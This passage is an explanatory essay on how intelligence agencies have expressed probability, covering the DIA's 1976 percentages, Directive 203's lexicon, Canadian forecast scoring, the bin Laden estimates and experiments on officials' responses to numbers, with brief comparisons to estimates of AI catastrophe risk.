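In April 1977, nine months after the agency extended the trial, the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published a study based on interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence. According to Marchio, the researchers found little concern about the usual style of estimates. People were satisfied with "probably" and "likely", although the researchers acknowledged that these words meant different things to different people. Nobody mentioned the experiments with numerical scales as an example to follow.

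The two results can be reconciled. Only 128 of the 750 readers the DIA surveyed replied (17%), so a majority of replies could be as few as 65 people, or about 9% of those asked. Someone who had barely noticed the percentages had little reason to answer. The survey also went to regular readers of the notices, while some of the people in the CIA study may never have seen one. It seems likely that a modest number of Pentagon readers came to like the percentages and that most other people did not miss them. This fits a May 1978 report by the White House budget office, which found that one Pentagon office had singled out the DIA's numbers for praise.

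Neither study tested whether the percentages were accurate or led to better decisions. In the survey's most favourable result, readers said they trusted the information more, but printing a number had not improved the evidence behind it. W. D. Robertson, a vice admiral at the agency, thought having to give numbers made analysts consider alternatives and their relative likelihoods. If he was right, some of the extra trust may have been justified, but nobody could tell how much without checking the percentages for accuracy.

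### Why it faded

Marchio did not find a definitive explanation in the archives for why the numbers disappeared, but several things probably contributed. The sponsors left, Ellsworth in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later, and the government abolished the National Security Council committee through which Marshall and Ellsworth had pressed their case in 1976. The next director, Eugene Tighe, had seen a paper in 1975 on stating uncertainties explicitly and doubted that "it could be done or would be useful". The agencies were also dealing with investigations by Congress, budget cuts and crises in Iran and Afghanistan, and few readers complained about the change.

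Some participating analysts feared that a percentage would suggest more exact knowledge than the evidence supported, especially when it began as a "hunch". Don Mathis, who wrote notices at the time, said that percentages "did not always work well". He blamed too little training in some cases and the agency's failure to consistently track whether its judgements were right.

The failure to record outcomes may have mattered most. With such a record, the agency could have checked its calibration, and the results would have either given the next director a reason to continue or shown that the sceptics were right. Without one, the argument had barely moved between 1964 and 1979. A Canadian intelligence unit later did record the outcomes of its forecasts.

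### Four per cent of estimates

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, examined 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates from 1964 to 1994. Only 16, or 4%, used numbers to express probability, even counting phrases such as "close to even". In 70, the analysts discussed several outcomes without saying, even in words, how likely each was. In 200, more than half, they considered only one possibility.

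Only one estimate considered more than two outcomes and gave each a numerical probability. It covered the 1990 crisis in the Soviet Union and set out four scenarios for the following year, each with a rough probability and a few lines of explanation. The sample contains only declassified estimates and leaves out the DIA's notices, so it does not measure the 1976 trial itself. But it suggests that the trial had little influence on the government's most prominent reports.

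Friedman and Zeckhauser think that analysts often try to find the right answer when they should be describing the uncertainty. They criticise the common idea of judging analysts by a "batting average", the share of calls they get right. Suppose an analyst in 2012 thought it 60% likely that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would stay in power through the year. If the analyst predicts that he will and earns one point for being right, the expected score is 0.6. If the analyst reports 60% and 40%, and earns whatever share went to the actual outcome, the expected score falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so the analyst does better by hiding the uncertainty. The Brier score reverses the incentive, because an honest 60% has an expected penalty of 0.24 and a flat prediction that Assad will stay has one of 0.40.

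The batting average, or the share of predictions that prove right, is especially unhelpful for catastrophes. An analyst who sees a 10% chance of disaster will be right nine times out of ten by predicting that there will be no disaster.

### From Iraq to Directive 203

The question returned after the Iraq war. In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had continued its weapons of mass destruction programmes and "probably" would have a nuclear weapon within the decade. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that the estimate's opening section had 42 paragraphs supporting the main view and a two-paragraph box for doubts about the nuclear programme. After the invasion, searchers found no such weapons. A commission on the intelligence failure reported in March 2005 that analysts had not made their assumptions clear, and called for "routine analytic practices for quantifying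 uncertainty".

The agencies mostly responded by explaining the words they used for likelihood. From 2005, estimates contained a page headed "What We Mean When We Say", which arranged terms from "remote" to "almost certainly" along a line without percentages. Mark Lowenthal, the official who had asked for the page, later wondered whether policymakers ever read it. In 2011 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended attaching numerical probabilities whenever possible.

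An official lexicon, a table that ties each probability word to a numerical range, finally came into force across the agencies in January 2015. It is part of a revision of Intelligence Community Directive 203, the rules for analysts issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) gives these equivalents:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
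|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive's table works reasonably well for questions such as whether one country will invade another, but badly for rare disasters. A 10% chance and a 19% chance of human extinction within a decade would both be "very unlikely". In Kent's table, 10% comes under "almost certainly not". The directive also has no term for anything below 1%, where some estimates of AI catastrophe fall, whereas Britain's risk register has three bands below 5%. Kent recognised part of the problem, warning in a footnote that calling an important event "improbable" when it had a 30% chance would probably sound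 much more negative than the writer intended.

Directive 203 also bars analysts from putting a level of confidence and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Confidence describes how well supported a judgement is, which the DIA's letters had also tried to show, but analysts had often used the word to mean probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser counted 19 such uses in the opening judgements of a 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, released by ODNI in 2024, describes continuing disagreement, despite the rule, about what confidence levels mean and an apparent habit of choosing "moderate" for most products.

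### The DIA says no

The directive's third column can be read as permitting percentages, and Marchio, who led the rewrite in 2014, describes numbers as an option under it. On 5 January 2015, three days after the director of national intelligence signed the directive, the DIA told its analysts in a memo that the agency "does not condone the use of probability percentages in its products" (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, 2017). The DIA had printed percentages in 1976, but its scale now used only words, with "possible" and "might" in a separate category called "undetermined", much as Kent had wanted.

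A familiar objection in the intelligence agencies was that numbers make judgments seem more precise than they are. A 2007 estimate stated that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". In NPR's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA military analyst, said there had been "a real injunction" against numbers. He said a 67% chance "sounds really precise" and makes analysts seem to know what will happen when they don't.

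This is a good argument against writing 67% on weak evidence, but a much weaker one against numbers in general, because an analyst can write "between 55% and 80%", which is what "likely" officially means. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that an analyst has to estimate the probability anyway to choose the right word from the table. Using words can also discard some of what the analyst knows. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts about world politics to match common verbal categories, including those recommended to intelligence analysts. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. The finding comes from questions whose answers later became known, so it can't show how much precision is worthwhile for an event like human extinction. Later experiments tested the separate question of whether officials put too much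 trust in a percentage.

Some analysts have a more personal reason to avoid numbers. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, cites Canadian analysts who worried that managers could use numbers to grade their performance. Dhami also argues that the official lexicons were not based on research, and describes a study in which 119 CIA analysts together listed 170 phrases they used for uncertainty.

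Analysts do not always use the lexicon they have. In *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a Cipher Brief opinion piece written while Tulsi Gabbard was director of national intelligence, a former analyst recalls that only "a tiny percentage" of the thousands of assessments they wrote and edited used the directive's framework. The analyst proposes four categories instead of seven, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points.

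The rules may change again. According to Marchio, ODNI was considering a second revision of the directive in September 2025. How to express uncertainty was a major part of it, and one idea was to use colours and shading. There was no sign of a new version by the following summer. In July 2026 a list of directives kept by the Federation of American Scientists still dated Directive 203 to January 2015, although it recorded 2025 amendments to others. A month later ODNI's public page on the rules, *IC Analytic Standards*, gave June 2023 as the latest approval. The 2015 table therefore appears to be still in force.

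## Canadian intelligence and the scoring of forecasts

The DIA printed percentages in the 1970s but did not consistently track whether its judgements were right. Thirty years later, Alan Barnes tracked this for the division he ran, the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes assessments of foreign developments for senior officials across the government. Between March 2005 and December 2011, the division's analysts gave a numerical probability to most of their forecasts, and Barnes recorded the outcomes.

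### Numbers for internal use

Barnes gave the analysts a set of phrases, each with a number out of ten. "Very unlikely" meant 1 and "almost certain" meant 9. The scale had nine points (0, 1, 2.5, 4, 5, 6, 7.5, 9 and 10), so analysts did not have to choose between 67% and 68%. Dhami notes that Barnes's scale, unlike the American and British tables, drew on research into how people use such phrases.

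*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) describes how Canadian intelligence analysts put numbers on their forecasts. The analyst first decided whether a judgement was a plain forecast, an explanation of a past event, or a conditional statement such as "if X happens, Y is likely". Only plain forecasts got a number, and those that said only that something "could" or "might" happen did not, because the words were too vague to translate. One analyst, for example, wrote that it was "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to start a war in the next six months. The analyst's manager reviewed the forecast and had the final say, usually after other experts and officials had commented on the draft.

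The numbers stayed in the internal versions, and policymakers received only the words. David Mandel, a government psychologist who joined Barnes in studying the results, explained in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, that the numbers still helped analysts remember what their words were supposed to mean and made it possible to measure accuracy. The programme therefore tested whether analysts could produce good probabilities, but not whether ministers would accept them.

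According to Dhami, Barnes found that Canadian analysts were reluctant to use numbers. They feared that managers would grade them, saw no good way to calculate a probability for events of this kind, and thought a figure would give readers a false sense of precision. The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* gives much the same reason for using words in British reports.

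The analysts were right that no formula gives the chance of a coup, but choosing a phrase takes the same judgement as choosing a number. Only a record of outcomes can show whether such judgements are any good. The numbers also stayed internal, so they could not mislead a minister.

The fear of grading was also reasonable, since the numbers were meant partly for scoring. But Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) argue in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that analysts may be worse off without scores. Managers who don't measure accuracy may judge analysts by how many reports they write, or favour those they agree with. Without scores, a usually accurate analyst who gets one important forecast wrong can't point to a record of accuracy. Agencies have the same problem. After the Arab Spring, members of Congress accused American intelligence agencies of failing to foresee the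 uprisings, and the agencies had no overall accuracy figures to use in their defence.

### Scoring 1,514 forecasts

Mandel and Barnes started with 3,881 judgements. Of these, 2,315 were plain forecasts, and 1,943 of those had numbers. Two experts from outside the division then decided whether each event had happened, and could give a clear answer for 1,562. Removing 48 forecasts that were made by teams or had incomplete data left 1,514 to score.

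The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. They seldom chose numbers between 40% and 60%, so they did not achieve this by avoiding difficult calls.

The average Brier score was 0.074, against 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. Mandel and Barnes split the score into three parts:

Brier score = variation in outcomes − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

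A forecaster would have scored 0.240 by giving every event the same probability, equal to the proportion of events that happened. The Canadian analysts' discrimination, or how well they separated events that happened from events that did not, lowered that score by 76%. In an earlier study by Philip Tetlock, the best political forecasters managed about 20%, though on different questions.

The square root of the calibration error is 0.127, so the analysts' probabilities were typically off by about 13 percentage points. Most of this error came from underconfidence. Events the analysts considered likely happened more often than their numbers implied, and events they considered unlikely happened less often.

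Underconfidence was greatest on hard forecasts and on those that mattered most to policymakers. This is unusual, because people tend to be overconfident about hard questions. Mandel and Barnes suspect that analysts become cautious when they have to defend their judgements to managers and sceptical readers. Training may add to the problem. According to *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, courses for analysts warn against overconfidence and virtually ignore underconfidence.

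These results might look better than they should because Mandel and Barnes left out the vaguest forecasts. They checked this by giving partial scores to forecasts with unclear outcomes, which raised the Brier score to 0.090. Treating forecasts without numbers as 50% gave a score of 0.097, which is still good.

Easy subjects don't seem to explain the analysts' result. Mandel and Barnes (2017) tested this in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, using 3,622 forecasts and translating the analysts' words into numbers themselves. They found that the main judgements, which reports presented as the most authoritative, were as accurate as the rest. However, they could not score 1,609 of the forecasts (44%), largely because of imprecise wording.

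Mandel and Irwin's *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021) reviewed about a decade of this work. Canadian forecasts were accurate whether or not the analysts had assigned numbers, but much of that accuracy was lost when readers interpreted the words for themselves. Mandel and Irwin therefore recommend giving readers the numbers, which Barnes's division had kept to itself.

### Correcting underconfidence

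If a group of forecasters is consistently too cautious, someone else can correct their numbers afterwards. Mandel and Barnes used this formula, where *f* is the original probability and *t* the corrected one:

*t* = *f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ)

When *a* is greater than 1, the formula pushes probabilities away from 50%. The best fit for the Canadian forecasts was *a* = 2.2. A forecast of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and raising 9 to the power of 2.2 gives odds of about 126 to 1, or 99.2%. Because the division's scale didn't include values like 99.2%, Mandel and Barnes also moved each result to the nearest point on the scale.

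| Analyst's probability | Result of the formula | Nearest point on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 25% | 8% | 10% |
| 40% | 29% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 71% | 75% |
| 75% | 92% | 90% |
| 90% | 99.2% | 100% |

The typical error fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2 with the formula and 4.6 with the rounded version. Mandel and Barnes chose the value of *a* using the same forecasts they used to measure the improvement, so new forecasts would probably improve less. They warn other agencies not to copy the correction without studying their own forecasts first. Even in Canada, policymakers who had learned that the division was too cautious might already be adjusting its forecasts in their heads, so applying the formula too would correct them twice.

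The rounded version has a more serious fault for rare disasters, because it turns a 10% danger into no danger. The Brier score barely penalizes this kind of error. If the true chance of an event is 1%, a forecaster who says 0% scores only 0.0001 worse on average than one who says 1%. The difference would matter much more to a government deciding whether to prepare for the event.

### Officials answering quick surveys

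Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found the opposite bias in a much larger group. He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who were studying at four defence colleges. They made 63,130 judgements, most about facts that anyone could check, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

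When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so they would have done better by answering 50% to everything. Members of the public who took one of the surveys online were about as overconfident.

Officials were also overconfident when they used words. Friedman had some of them answer with official phrases instead of percentages, and 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. This is evidence against the idea that numbers cause overconfidence and that words would prevent it.

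The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were shown. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The two average answers should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. Surveys on AI usually ask for the chance that a catastrophe happens, so the same tendency may inflate their results somewhat.

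Friedman had a randomly chosen group of officials spend about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier classes had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, better than the 0.291 of officials who had not seen the material. They improved mainly by becoming more cautious, and they still did worse than they would have by always answering 50%. Each person took only one survey, so the study could not show how long the effect lasts.

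The Canadian analysts had time to research their own regions, and managers and colleagues reviewed what they wrote. Friedman's officials answered 30 to 40 questions that someone else had chosen, with nothing at stake, so Friedman treats their results as a measure of intuition. These conditions probably explain much of the difference between the two groups' results, but careful review doesn't guarantee good calibration. Friedman cites a study of 199 judgements on nuclear proliferation from American National Intelligence Estimates, which were quite overconfident at first and improved over time. Another study, of 99 forecasts by American analysts, found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others.

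The two groups would therefore need opposite corrections. The formula lowers the Canadian analysts' 10% to less than 1%, whereas statements that Friedman's officials gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. A policymaker who hears "10%" needs to know which kind of forecaster gave it, but no comparable record exists for Evan Hubinger's or Geoffrey Hinton's estimates of AI catastrophe.

### How much precision is worth having

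Even a well-calibrated forecaster might gain nothing from exact percentages. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers answered questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its verbal category, so that anything in the official American range for "likely" (55–80%) became 67.5%, and compared the Brier scores before and after.

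The table shows how much worse the score became on the median question.

| Forecasters | Seven official phrases | Three levels (low, medium, high) | Two levels (likely or unlikely) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

The loss from the official phrases is consistent but small. Most of the damage comes from cruder language, such as "we assess that", which means only that something is more likely than not. However, the test assumes that readers take "likely" to mean exactly 67.5%. Real readers' interpretations vary widely, as Sherman Kent found with "serious possibility", so the official phrases probably lose more in practice than the table suggests.

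The results also partly support people who distrust a figure like 67%. Superforecasters could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability on average, far fewer than the 101 whole percentages. An hour of training in probability and working in a team both predicted who benefited from precision, while education and skill with numbers did not. This suggests that agencies could teach the skill to Kent's "poets" as well as his "mathematicians".

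Precision improved superforecasters' scores most near the ends of the scale. Friedman and colleagues also tried seven categories of equal width, the lowest covering 0% to 14%. Rounding forecasts within that category made the superforecasters' median score 32% worse, compared with 1% worse for forecasts near 50%. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the lowest probabilities slightly improved the median score. The difference between 2% and 10%, roughly that between the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and Hubinger, may therefore be informative when the forecasters have a strong record, but not very informative otherwise.

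### Waiting for the outcome

All these methods depend on finding out what happened. Most of Friedman's survey questions already had answers. The Canadian forecasts covered periods of up to about a year, and the tournament forecasts came an average of 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues say their data cannot show how much precision is worth on questions that take several years to resolve.

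Some analysts think accuracy is the wrong goal even for shorter forecasts. One analyst quoted by MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, called forecasting "a fool's errand". Another argued that when a forecast event fails to happen, nobody can tell whether the forecast was accurate. That is largely true of a single forecast, but accuracy can be judged over many. If an analyst gives 100 separate events a 10% chance each and only one happens, the estimates should probably have been nearer 1%.

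Forecasts of human extinction cannot be scored against a hundred cases, and whether skill at forecasting elections and ceasefires carries over to forecasting extinction is a separate question. Barnes needed nearly seven years of reports to learn that his analysts were too cautious, and this was possible only because the events they forecast soon either happened or didn't.

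## How officials react to percentages: the bin Laden decision and later experiments

Alan Barnes's analysts kept their numbers out of the reports that Canadian policymakers read. In spring 2011, President Barack Obama's advisers directly gave him estimates, as percentages, of the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The estimates ranged from 30% to 95%, and Obama found the discussion confusing.

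### The Abbottabad estimates

American intelligence officers had followed a man who they thought had once carried messages for bin Laden. In a phone call, the man had said he was "with the same people as before". They found a compound where a tall man lived and never left the premises. The owner could have been bin Laden, another terrorist, a drug dealer or some other rich recluse. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, count roughly 40 intelligence reviews of the question and several meetings between Obama and senior officials.

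Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, pieces together from several published accounts what the advisers told Obama:

| Who | Chance that bin Laden was there |
|---|---|
| Head of the CIA's bin Laden unit | 95% |
| Several others | around 70% or 80% |
| Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director | 60% |
| "Red teams", analysts whose job was to argue the sceptical case | as low as 30% or 40% |

Obama reportedly said at the time that the debate had produced "not more certainty but more confusion". A week after the raid that killed bin Laden, he told *60 Minutes* that "this was still a 55-45 situation", according to a radio transcript from WUSF (2014). In other accounts he said fifty-fifty. James Clapper, director of national intelligence at the time of the raid, recalled in 2018 that the advisers had talked a lot about percentages, which he called "not particularly meaningful" because the judgements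 were subjective.

Morell said that the advisers were all looking at the same information and disagreed because of their past experience. He had taken part in the debate over Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, and it left him wary of drawing conclusions from partial evidence.

### Averaging the estimates

Friedman and Zeckhauser think Obama could have turned the estimates into one number. If four of them (40%, 60%, 80% and 95%) seemed equally plausible, the president should have taken the average:

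(40 + 60 + 80 + 95) / 4 = 68.75

That is about 69%, or roughly two in three, and well above fifty-fifty.

They justify the averaging with a game. A player wins a prize by drawing a red marble from one of two urns. In one urn 40% of the marbles are red, in the other 80%, and the player cannot tell which is which. If the player is equally likely to pick either urn, the chance of winning is half of 40% plus half of 80%, which is 60%. A player who insists on 50% contradicts that assumption by treating the 40% urn as the more likely pick. If the player has reason to think the 80% urn is twice as likely, the chance becomes (80 + 80 + 40) / 3, or 67%.

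Giving the Abbottabad estimates equal weight is hard to defend. The red teams had instructions to be sceptical, so Friedman and Zeckhauser would give their estimate less weight. The head of the bin Laden unit may have been too attached to the unit's theory. Excluding the red teams raises the average to 78%, and excluding the unit head as well brings it to 70%. Obama could have reached 50% by averaging Morell's estimate with the red teams', but only by ignoring everyone who gave higher estimates.

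Averaging also goes wrong when the estimators know different things. In another of Friedman and Zeckhauser's examples, two analysts start by thinking there is a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour this year. One learns that the country is secretly importing arms and raises the estimate to 30%. The other learns of large, unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. The average is 35%, but an analyst who knew both facts should give a higher probability than either of them. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the rules of probability give about 84%. Averaging was more reasonable for Abbottabad because, if Morell was right, everyone had seen the same evidence.

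Averaging Evan Hubinger's 10% and the expert panel's 2% for an AI catastrophe would make even less sense, because the two figures refer to different events and dates.

Friedman and Zeckhauser suspect that Obama either leaned towards caution or settled on fifty-fifty, as people often do with complicated questions. They accept that a president may want very good odds before sending troops into Pakistan, but they think this should affect the odds he requires, not his estimate of them. Otherwise the same caution leads people to understate the chance of finding bin Laden and overstate the chance of a terrorist attack. AI researchers who round up their p(doom) to be on the safe side make the same mistake of mixing how likely the event is with how bad it would be.

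*The Point Of Probabilities*, an essay on the economist John Kay's website, argues that Obama was not estimating the odds at all, but had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was in the compound. Obama's own words give this some support, because he followed "55-45" by saying that "we could not say definitively that bin Laden was there", and people do say "fifty-fifty" when they mean "I don't know". Still, Obama had to choose, and by ordering the raid he showed that he thought the odds were good enough, whatever they were. The better estimate of 69% would have led to the same decision, since it would have mattered only to a president who was willing to raid at two in three but not at one in two.

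A single percentage doesn't show how much new information might change it. If another month of watching the compound would probably leave the 69% estimate unchanged, there is little reason to wait. If it could move the estimate to 95% or 20%, waiting is worth more, though the target might leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to report this "responsiveness" separately. In later experiments, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) split confidence into three parts (the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and responsiveness) and found that each had a different effect on national security professionals. The letters that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) printed beside its percentages in 1976 covered only the reliability of the evidence.

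### A ten-point rise in the risk of war

Israeli officials had shown even less interest in percentages in 1975. Their intelligence services had failed to foresee the 1973 war, in which more than 2,300 Israeli soldiers died, and the government was open to new methods. Henry Kissinger was trying to negotiate an agreement between Egypt and Israel, and passed on the CIA's view that failure would have dire consequences. Israel's foreign minister, Yigal Allon, was sceptical and wanted a separate analysis.

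Zvi Lanir, who ran a new research centre in the foreign ministry, prepared it with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, later a Nobel laureate. In *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975*, Lanir and Kahneman (2006) compare what they hoped to build to a cockpit. Each dial would show the probability of an event that worried Israel's leaders, such as a war with Syria or the loss of Iranian oil, and the leaders would notice when a dial moved.

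They drew up a list of 22 such events. Interviewers then asked 19 people (intelligence analysts, academics and ministry staff) how likely each event was by the end of the year if the talks succeeded, and how likely if they failed in any of four ways. To help people find a number, the interviewers had them choose between betting on the event and betting on a wheel of fortune. The interviews averaged three hours, and the resulting report had fewer than 2,000 words. Its main warning was that failure of the talks would make war more likely.

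The ministry's director-general looked at the figure for war with Syria and said, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." Lanir and Kahneman were shocked. If a new war had been as deadly as the last one, ten extra percentage points of risk would have added a tenth of that war's toll, or about 230 Israeli soldiers, to the expected deaths. Allon politely called the probabilities "interesting", but found the report unusually helpful because a few of its judgements and arguments were surprising and made the minister think harder.

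The director-general may have been right to distrust the figure, though not for the reason given. Lanir and Kahneman went back to the report decades later and concluded that its central judgements were "profoundly flawed". The probabilities were implausibly close to 50%. Worse, the respondents had answered an easier question than the one the interviewers asked, by considering only what a failure of the talks would cause directly. They said that a failure would make war more likely but would not affect the chance that the governments of Jordan or Saudi Arabia fell. Yet a war would have made those governments less stable, so a failure of the talks should have raised the chance of their falling too.

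Forecasters face the same difficulty when asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe under slow and under rapid progress. Rapid progress could affect the risk both directly and through how governments and rival companies respond to it, and a forecaster can easily leave out those responses.

Afterward, Kahneman had much less faith that leaders would use formal decision analysis. Lanir doubted that numerical probabilities were useful at all. Both still liked the short format, and both thought that a change in an estimate could be informative even when the estimate itself was wrong.

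### Words against percentages

If anything, Obama and the Israeli officials gave the numbers too little weight. People in intelligence agencies usually fear that officials will give them too much, because a percentage makes a guess look scientific. If they are right, someone who reads "65%" should be more willing to act, or less inclined to wait for more information, than someone who reads "likely".

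Friedman and colleagues, who reported the DIA's 2015 ban on percentages, ran two experiments with 407 national security officials at two American military colleges and 3,017 people recruited online. The first experiment tested this fear on all the officials and 1,458 of the online respondents. Most of the officials were American officers at about the rank of colonel, and a quarter were civilians from the intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies.

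Participants read short fictional cases about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. In one version of the rescue, ISIS is holding three American aid workers in Syria. Some participants, chosen at random, read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected compound and that, if they were there, it was "very likely" that special forces could bring them out alive. Others read 65% and 80% instead. Participants then rated their support for the mission, and for waiting for more information, on a scale of one to seven. Each case also had optimistic and pessimistic versions, with better or worse odds.

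One group of 199 officials saw only the middle version of the rescue. When percentages replaced words, average support for acting fell from 5.33 to 4.52, and average support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The other 208 officials saw all three cases. The table shows how much this change in wording affected support for acting.

| Participants | Middle version of the rescue | All cases and versions |
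|---|---|---|
| 199 officials | −0.81 | not shown to them |
| 208 officials | −0.92 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| 1,458 online respondents | −0.98 | −0.45 |

Percentages never consistently made people keener to act. It is less clear how much they made officials more cautious. The 208 officials saw nine combinations of case and version, and percentages significantly reduced their willingness to act only in the middle version of the rescue. With nine comparisons, one such result could easily be luck. But the same story produced nearly the same drop in the other two groups, so the effect seems real for that story at least.

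Arithmetic may explain part of the extra caution. "Likely" and "very likely" both sound encouraging, so a reader may conclude that the rescue will probably work. A reader with the percentages can multiply them, and 0.65 × 0.80 gives only a 52% chance of getting the hostages out alive. Friedman and colleagues say that the extra caution could reflect more careful thought about risk or merely a dislike of basing decisions on numbers, and that caution is sometimes the wrong choice.

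Every version of the rescue story also told readers that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. The results therefore apply better to a good intelligence report than to a headline, which usually gives the percentage without that warning. The odds in the story were also mostly in the middle of the scale, far from a 1% or 2% chance of disaster. And hesitating meant the same thing for everyone who read about the rescue, whereas an official who becomes more cautious about AI might delay either the release of a model or the law that would restrict it.

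Friedman reports that many of the officials insisted fine distinctions in probability would not affect their decisions, although their answers in the experiments showed that they did. The CIA's 1977 study found little demand for numbers, but it relied on interviews, and people may not be good judges of what they would do with a percentage.

### Estimating in numbers

Numbers did cause problems when officials had to produce them. In their second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked the 208 officials and the other 1,561 online respondents 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014 and whether Syria's president would be dead or out of the country within six months. Some respondents answered in percentages, and others chose from seven phrases.

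The officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words. They were too sure of themselves. Their answers were an average of 26 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used words, and their most confident answers hurt their scores the most.

The size of this effect depends on how the words are converted into numbers. Scoring an answer of "remote" requires deciding whether it means 3% or 10%, and under other reasonable conversions the gap shrank to between 6% and 11%. Part of the gap may also come from the verbal scale, because a person who has to choose between "very likely" and "almost certain" cannot say 100%. The weakest participants accounted for much of the rest. Officials who scored better than the median showed no significant difference between numbers and words.

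*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, the later survey of nearly 1,900 officials, weakens the finding further. About 12,700 of its answers were in words, and answering in words rather than numbers made no meaningful difference. Friedman and colleagues had already suspected in 2017 that training would fix most of the problem. On balance, they read their two experiments as support for using numbers, but warned advocates not to present precision as "a free lunch".

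An official who reads a percentage is therefore in a different position from the expert who comes up with it. The experiments give little reason to withhold percentages from officials and more reason to ask how an expert arrived at one, especially if the expert has no training in estimating probabilities and no record of past forecasts.

### Who gets the blame

Advisers also worry about being blamed afterwards. If an adviser says that a coup is unlikely and it happens, the adviser can argue that "unlikely" never meant "impossible", or even that people misunderstood the word. An adviser who wrote "20%" has less room to argue.

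In two experiments, Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that forecasters who gave an event a low probability and then saw it happen kept more credibility if they had used a number instead of words. Earlier research had found the same, but had looked only at forecasts that turned out wrong. When Collins and Mandel added low-probability forecasts that turned out right, the result reversed, and forecasters who had used words had more credibility. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference.

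Unlikely events usually don't happen, so an adviser who wants to look good in most years should use words rather than a number. Giving a number protects the adviser only in the rare year when the disaster happens. Someone advising on a catastrophe that may be decades away therefore has only a weak incentive to give one. But losing credibility with participants in an experiment is much milder than facing a congressional inquiry, so the results are weak evidence of how strong the incentive is in government.

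Collins and Mandel also found that words convey a forecaster's recommendation better than numbers do, but convey the probability less well. "Unlikely", for example, sounds like advice not to worry. Geoffrey Hinton uses 10% as a warning rather than a prediction, so words may suit his purpose better.

Friedman argues from experiments and from the history of supposed intelligence failures that vague language often makes blame worse, because critics can choose the least flattering reading. His best example is the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in April 1961. President John F. Kennedy had asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, whether the plan was feasible. They reported that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". The officer who wrote the report, David Gray, meant this as a warning, the way a C is a "fair" grade. The head of the Marine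 Corps took it to mean the plan should work, and supporters of the invasion quoted it in their briefings. Kennedy later complained that the chiefs "had just sat there nodding, saying it would work".

Fifteen years later, Gray told a historian that the chiefs had put the odds of success at about three in ten, and he still regretted not insisting on figures. A report with that figure in it would have been hard to mistake for an endorsement, and the chiefs could have pointed to it after the invasion failed.

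### The dispute over *War and Chance*

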